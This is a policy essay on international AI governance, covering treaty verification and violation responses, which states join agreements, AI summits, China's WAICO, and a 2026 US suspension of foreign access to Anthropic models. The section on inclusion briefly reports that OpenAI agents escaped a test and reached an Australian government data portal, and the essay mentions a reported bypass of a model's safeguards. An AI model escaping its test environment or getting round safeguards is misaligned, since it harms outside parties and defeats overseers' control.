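Verification plans usually do not go beyond detecting violations. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they do not specify what should follow a violation or what response would deter one.

A single alarm should rarely lead to punishment. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is cheating this year, and that a monitoring layer raises an alarm in 90 percent of years with cheating and 10 percent of years without. After one alarm, the chance that the rival is cheating is about 32 percent. If a second layer with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the chance rises to 81 percent, and a third alarm raises it to over 97 percent. These figures hold only if the layers fail independently, so two sensors that rely on the same corrupted recordings should be counted as one layer.

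The response also has to be fast, because 100,000 chips can finish a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. The two governments could agree on a schedule like this one before any dispute arises:

| Finding | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| One unexplained alarm | The accused state explains it, and the verifier takes extra samples from the same data centre | 2 days |
| The explanation conflicts with the records, or another layer also raises an alarm | Inspectors visit, and the operator pauses the disputed job | 5 days |
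| The state refuses access, or inspectors confirm a violation | The chips stay switched off under observation, and the other side may suspend an equivalent limit | Immediately |

Pausing a job costs the company running it money, so the agreement should compensate the company if the suspicion proves wrong. Otherwise a government could use false accusations to delay a competitor. Switching chips off is crude, but inspectors can easily confirm it without learning anything about the model. Barnett treats it as the last resort when states trust no other method.

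A state may refuse to cooperate with verification. Baker and colleagues suggest that other states could presume a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or treat the refusal itself as a breach. The second option is safer because an innocent state may also refuse, as Iraq did, and a rule against refusal would let other states respond without claiming to know what a site contained.

The right to demand an inspection is of little use if no state exercises it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can call for inspectors to visit a suspected site in another member state at short notice, yet no state did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Demanding an inspection amounts to accusing another state, and it is embarrassing to be wrong. A fixed number of random visits each year would let inspectors go to a suspicious site without any state having to make an accusation.

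The violator may also be a company that has deceived its own government. If that government is offered a chance to investigate and punish the company, it can correct the breach without admitting to a breach of its own. The offer should expire quickly, because a government that ordered the violation would also blame a company.

The Soviet record suggests that responding to a violation can work but may take a long time. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space. The United States stayed in the treaty but made the radar an obstacle to new agreements. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and his government agreed to dismantle the radar. Dodge and Hochberg are right that the Soviet Union cheated,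 but in this case the United States detected the violation and eventually got it reversed.

Six years would be far too long for an AI violation. A radar takes years to finish and inspectors can watch workers take it apart, whereas a trained model is a file of perhaps a terabyte that anyone with access can copy in hours. Even if a state deleted the model, it could not prove that no copy survived. Once a training run is complete, the other side can only ask for compensation, such as the right to test the model and train one of equal ability, or for monitoring of the chips that could run it. Both are much worse than stopping the training run. An annual inspection could miss the entire violation, so an agreement needs continuous monitoring of the largest clusters.

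## Deciding which states take part

The United States and China could agree to monitor each other's largest clusters without involving anyone else. But many of the data centres, software makers and possible victims of an AI incident are in other countries, and their governments may want a say in the rules. The designer of an agreement can begin with the two leading powers, a group of like-minded states, or a forum open to every state.

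An agreement between the United States and China would cover most notable new AI models. American institutions produced 59 such models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to figures from a UN report cited in *After Geneva, AI Governance Must Confront the Trust Deficit* (Chagas, 2026). The two countries therefore accounted for 88 percent of the total.

Adding states makes agreement harder and leaks more likely. Suppose each government independently has a 95 percent chance of accepting a strict clause and a 1 percent chance each year of leaking a shared secret.

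| Number of states | Chance that all accept the clause | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 percent | 2 percent |
| 10 | 60 percent | 10 percent |
| 38 | 14 percent | 32 percent |
| 193 (the whole UN) | 0.005 percent | 86 percent |

Real governments influence one another, so these figures only illustrate the problem. Negotiators also usually soften a clause until everyone can accept it rather than let it fail, so a large forum is more likely to produce a weak text than none.

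| | The United States and China | A like-minded group | All states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast when both leaders want a deal, but one quarrel can stop the work | Fairly fast, because officials already know each other | Usually slow |
| Secrecy | Each side shares only what it would let a rival know | Best suited to confidential evidence | Suitable only for information that could safely become public |
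| Legitimacy | Low in other countries | High among members, low in China and much of the developing world | Highest |
| Coverage of risk | Most frontier models, but few of the places where harm may occur | American models and most of the chip supply chain, but Chinese models only if their weights are open | Every country, though often without military AI |
| Enforcement | Each side can suspend its own commitments | Members can withhold chips and access to their markets | Weak against the great powers, which can veto UN sanctions |

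### The case for starting small

Rivals may be able to agree only to limits they can check each other's compliance with. In July 1963, after years of fruitless talks, American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on the inspections needed to detect them. They then opened the treaty to all states, and more than 100 joined. France and China refused, and China kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

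In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) warn that the UN's habit of deciding by consensus may reduce any AI agreement to the lowest common denominator. They also doubt that the United States or China would accept binding rules of any kind at present, because the United States can regulate its companies at home if it wants to, and China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training methods.

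The paper dates from March, when talks on global AI governance seemed to have stopped. The United States and China have since agreed to a dialogue on AI, but neither has accepted an enforceable limit, so the paper's main judgement still holds. China's objection to sharing weights is also less of an obstacle for its many open-weight models.

Wilkinson and colleagues expect rapid progress only after a crisis. They advise governments to draft modular agreements now and give their AI institutes formal powers to use in an emergency. The response to Chernobyl supports this advice and shows that a broad forum can act quickly. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency had adopted a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents. Because the agency already existed, governments did not have to settle who would take part first.

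### The case for including everyone

States without frontier AI are exposed to its failures. OpenAI's escaped agents reached an Australian government data portal, though Australia had no part in the test that went wrong. Poorer countries may be at greater risk because their hospitals and utilities often run old software and have few people to repair it.

Excluded states can also obstruct an agreement. The November chip rule covers Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil. Inspectors would need those governments' permission to count chips there. Indonesia and Brazil had already joined China's new AI organisation in July.

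When the strongest states write most of the rules, other states may demand concessions or refuse to join. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, drafted much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Other states then insisted on a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. India considered the treaty discriminatory, refused to join and tested a nuclear device in 1974.

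Rebecca Finlay, who heads the nonprofit Partnership on AI, prefers the example of aviation. Governments created a UN agency for it under a 1944 agreement, and common rules helped make flying very safe, she argues in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026). The comparison is incomplete because an airline has to land abroad, so even a small country can turn away an unsafe one, while an AI model can cause damage in a country where its developer has no office. The Soviet Union stayed out of the aviation agency until 1970, which shows that a forum meant for everyone can begin useful work without a great power. Such a forum would be of little help in AI, however, if the missing power had the most dangerous models.

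### Four summits and their signatures

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three more had taken place by February 2026, with a different set of signatories each time.

| Summit | Who signed the main texts | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | China had no part in a separate plan for testing models |
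| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement | China signed neither |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | The United States and Britain refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and Britain | Most developing countries, though many attended |

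The United States and China both signed the main text at only two summits, Bletchley and New Delhi, and neither text obliged them to do anything specific. In Paris the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation. Britain objected that the Paris text was unclear about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The New Delhi declaration received the most signatures, but its commitments were voluntary and general.

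That pattern fits the warning about weak consensus texts, but the hosts had also changed the subject. Britain had asked governments to discuss catastrophic risk, whereas France and India gave more attention to investment, jobs and wider access to AI. Some of the loss of detail on safety therefore came from the hosts' choice of priorities and would have happened even with fewer countries taking part.

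Smaller groups did the more practical work at the early summits. On the second day at Bletchley, Western governments and a few partners agreed with leading companies that governments should test models before release. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. One was the Chinese company Zhipu, now Z.ai, although China signed neither of the summit's government texts. A company may be able to join a safety arrangement before its government does, if the government does not object.

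### Scientific reports and the UN

The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About 100 experts worked on the first full edition, published in January 2025, and 30 countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers. The report sorted AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as dependence on a few AI providers.

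The report recommends no policies, which makes it easier for rival governments to support. Even so, the United States declined to back the second edition in February 2026. The experts who write it rely on what companies and researchers publish, so the report can show what the public evidence supports but cannot settle a dispute about an unreleased model.

The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 without a vote. When it appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's powers. Neither the panel nor the dialogue deals with military AI.

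The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July, and the first dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that most nations had had no say in decisions about AI that would shape their futures. The dialogue lets governments compare views but cannot bind them, and the panel cannot make a company open its records.

The panel's report puts the number of countries outside the major discussions of AI governance at 118, according to Chagas. That is 61 percent of the UN's members, and most are in the Global South. The figure comes from the UN's trade and development body but predates the panel. A UN advisory group published the same number in September 2024 after counting the countries that had joined none of seven initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley and Seoul declarations.

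The count therefore leaves out the New Delhi declaration, China's organisation and the UN's own dialogue, and an updated count would be lower. It would still overstate participation if signing a general declaration counted the same as taking part in testers' discussions of their results.

### China's new organisation

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes WAICO, which is not a UN agency, as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

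The first signatories included ten African and twelve Asian states, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026), an Arabic news report. The Business Times' *Waico* notes that no member of the G7 or the EU signed. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam followed on 31 July.

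By November the organisation had 38 founding members and was still preparing for full operation, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November that China was the first to ratify the agreement. Russia's government had accepted it by 18 November, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026).

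It is less clear whether the agreement is now in force, because Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as the date of both the agreement and the Russian decree that accepted it. Klerk.ru lists the organisation's tasks as exchanging experience and technology, coordinating national strategies, running joint research and education projects, and bringing AI into industry and medicine. A country might gain a great deal from this work, but none of it would involve checking claims about dangerous models.

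### Inclusion and self-interest

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the New Delhi summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

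American officials fear that an international bureaucracy would slow their companies down and give authoritarian governments influence over them. They have some reason to worry, since most UN members build no frontier models and would lose little directly from a strict limit on them. But this is an objection to regulation, and a global forum that passed on warnings and compared test methods would not restrain American companies. The United States could therefore join such a forum without changing its position on regulation.

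China argues for a larger role for the UN, because every state has a seat there. Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres said at the same conference that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reported that Xi also criticised countries that stretch national security to cover AI, or put their own security above that of others, and that he offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI courses and seminars.

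The offer also benefits China, which gains supporters in disputes over export controls. Officials who train on Chinese systems may later buy them, and Huawei showed its newest AI computing system at the same conference. The Business Times suggests that WAICO could shape how countries use AI even without formal authority, though it reports that Western observers tend to dismiss the organization as a show.

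American partnerships also have a commercial purpose. Wilkinson and colleagues note that Pax Silica, the American initiative on AI supply chains, bases cooperation on supply security and economic advantage rather than shared democratic values. They add that many developing countries put access to computing power and data ahead of writing their own AI rules. Such a country may want the training a great power offers even if it understands the motive behind the offer.

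A prospective member could ask whether it would be able to use the forum against its sponsor. In WAICO, for example, Indonesia might ask whether it could propose a test of a Chinese model and publish a bad result. In an American-led group, Britain might ask whether it could test an American model when the US government would prefer it to wait. Britain gained some evidence on that question in 2026.

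### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably screen users by nationality. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* notes that US export controls had until then focused on chips and tools rather than access to AI itself.

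The order did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic believed that officials had heard of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It reviewed a demonstration and found that the method had identified only a few minor software flaws that were already known. It said other public models could find them too. Foreign governments had to rely mostly on the account of a company that wanted its product back on sale.

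The department eased some of the restrictions on Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the rest on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to address the security risks and work with the government on standards for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reported that Fable 5 became available to the public again, but Mythos 5 only to vetted American organisations.

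The order treated allies no better than rivals. Britain's AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, yet the order contained no exception for British testers. A European Commission spokesman said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Semafor's *US’ Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears* reported that European leaders united in calling for their own frontier models.

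European researchers disagreed about the remedy. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run capable models itself. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete, and proposed securing access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by the threat of trade measures. An ordinary contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June, because the company had to obey the order. Röttger's approach would therefore need a commitment from the American government.

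In July the European Commission acknowledged that companies develop frontier AI mostly outside the EU and that opaque decisions often determine who can use it (Sevenard and Cook, 2026, *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*). Europe at least has a large market to bargain with. A country with little to offer American companies has more reason to choose Chinese open-weight models, because nobody can remotely switch off a downloaded copy. However, the country would have no guarantee of getting the next version.

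The uncertainty continued after June. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic left AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time with Mythos 5.1, which was released on 1 September. AISI's director told Parliament that no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold several more models from Britain until American officials had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that a senior US official justified this by saying "they're American companies".

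British testers did examine OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so they were not shut out completely. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that by 11 October the White House had reversed its decision to block them, while Britain was preparing to call for international regulation. Even so, a close ally with one of the best testing teams in the world had lost access with no right of appeal. An agreement on joint testing should therefore specify who may suspend a foreign evaluator, what reasons they must give and when the suspension expires.

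### What a real part requires

A country can take part in a meeting with one diplomat and a prepared speech, but to judge a claim about AI, it needs people who can read a test report and notice what is missing. Chagas cites UN figures showing that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, so many diplomats may arrive without even clear instructions on what to ask for.

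Most governments could afford a small testing team. An open-weight model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so two servers with eight chips each are enough to run it. At 3 dollars an hour for each chip, renting them all year costs about 420,000 dollars. Ten specialists at 100,000 dollars each bring the total to about 1.4 million dollars, which ten neighbouring countries could share.

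Such a team could repeat other institutes' tests and write new ones, but it could not match a large institute's elicitation. Britain initially committed £100 million over two years to AISI, and Wilkinson and colleagues point out that a leading company spends more than that in a week. Experienced testers are also scarce, so a secondment of a year or two at an established institute might help a new team more than a donation of chips.

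The team would still need access to closed models. The least burdensome form is a developer-supervised account with the safety filters switched off. The developer could give the account to a regional group to avoid dealing with 50 separate institutes. After June, the group would also want the American government to promise notice before cutting off the account.

Smaller states can also contribute tests in local languages, as they did in the international network's joint exercises. The UN panel found that facilities for evaluating AI remain concentrated in a few languages and places. Suppose a model refuses 95 percent of dangerous requests in English but only 70 percent in Swahili. Testers would need about 33 varied requests in each language to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this gap, and more if the gap were smaller.

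Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* proposes linking regional networks of institutes that develop this expertise and contribute to shared standards, and cites the Smart Africa AI Council as a start. A regional network spreads the cost but may favour its largest member's languages. National officials may also know little about remote communities in their own country. In a study of Afro-Brazilian and Indigenous communities, Chagas found that people relied on trusted local leaders to interpret new technology. Those leaders could help choose test cases.

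Control of the agenda matters more than a vote. One vote in 193 rarely changes a decision, but a country that can add a question to the test list is certain to get an answer. Smaller states should also have the right to attach a dissent to a report. A large state could still block any resolution critical of its models, but it could not then claim that every state had agreed.

If the United States or China controlled the funding, smaller states would have a reason to avoid awkward questions. Having several governments pay five years of contributions in advance would make it harder for any one of them to punish an unfavourable result by withholding money.

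### A layered arrangement for cyberattacks

Governments do not have to choose one size of forum for everything. Suppose a new closed American model can break into the controllers that run a city's water pumps. The attack method has to stay secret until utilities can protect themselves, but every country with such pumps needs the warning. The work could be divided as follows:

| Group | What it sees | What it does |
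|---|---|---|
| The developer, the American institute and the maker of the controllers | The full logs and the attack code | Restricts the model and repairs the controllers |
| Ten institutes, including the American and Chinese ones and at least one from each region | Scores, test conditions and the names of affected products | Asks for repeat tests and approves the warning |
| A question panel of 12 states, eight of which build no frontier models | Summaries of earlier tests | Chooses half of the systems on which testers try the model |
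| All governments | The warning, the protective steps and how sure the testers are | Protects its own systems and may challenge the conclusion |

The question panel identifies dangers that American testers might overlook. For example, an East African member could ask for a test on mobile-phone payment systems, which handle a large share of everyday payments in the region. The panel would choose only half of the systems, and American and Chinese institutes would choose the other half, so a majority on the panel could not steer the tests away from the most serious attacks.

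On day 1 of this invented case, the model takes over a replica of the pump controller in 11 of 20 attempts. The company restricts the model and sends the logs to the manufacturer. The ten institutes see the results on day 3. The manufacturer has an update ready on day 14, and all governments receive a warning that utilities are at risk until they install it.

Indonesia challenges that conclusion because many of its waterworks use an older controller that the manufacturer no longer updates. Three referees, drawn by lot from institutes outside the United States and Indonesia, read the logs on a computer that prevents copying. They ask for a new test, and on day 21 the model takes over the older controller in 14 of 20 attempts. The institutes then correct their advice and tell utilities to disconnect the older controllers from the internet. Indonesia's challenge has exposed a danger that the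 first test missed, although Indonesia never sees the attack code.

The rules would have to set a deadline for an answer, perhaps ten days. The referees could uphold the conclusion, change it or report that they could not check it. A government could make only a few challenges a year and would have to give evidence for each. Otherwise, a rival could reconstruct the attack by asking a series of narrow questions.

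The American government could break the arrangement by refusing to let foreign referees see the logs, and after June nobody should assume that it would make an exception for allies. The referees would then have to report that they could not check the conclusion, and other governments should treat any reassurance as unproven. An intelligence agency might also keep the flaw secret for its own use, and the other groups would then never hear of it.

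The two-week delay is also a weakness. If criminals exploited the same flaw on day 5, utilities in the outer group would suffer even though a few governments already knew about it. The rules should therefore require an immediate warning to everyone at the first sign of a real attack, even if no update is available and hostile governments would also read the warning.

The inner group could not keep its findings about an open-weight model secret for long, because anyone with enough chips could repeat the test. The institutes would do better to warn every government within a day or two and spend the remaining time helping the countries with the oldest equipment.
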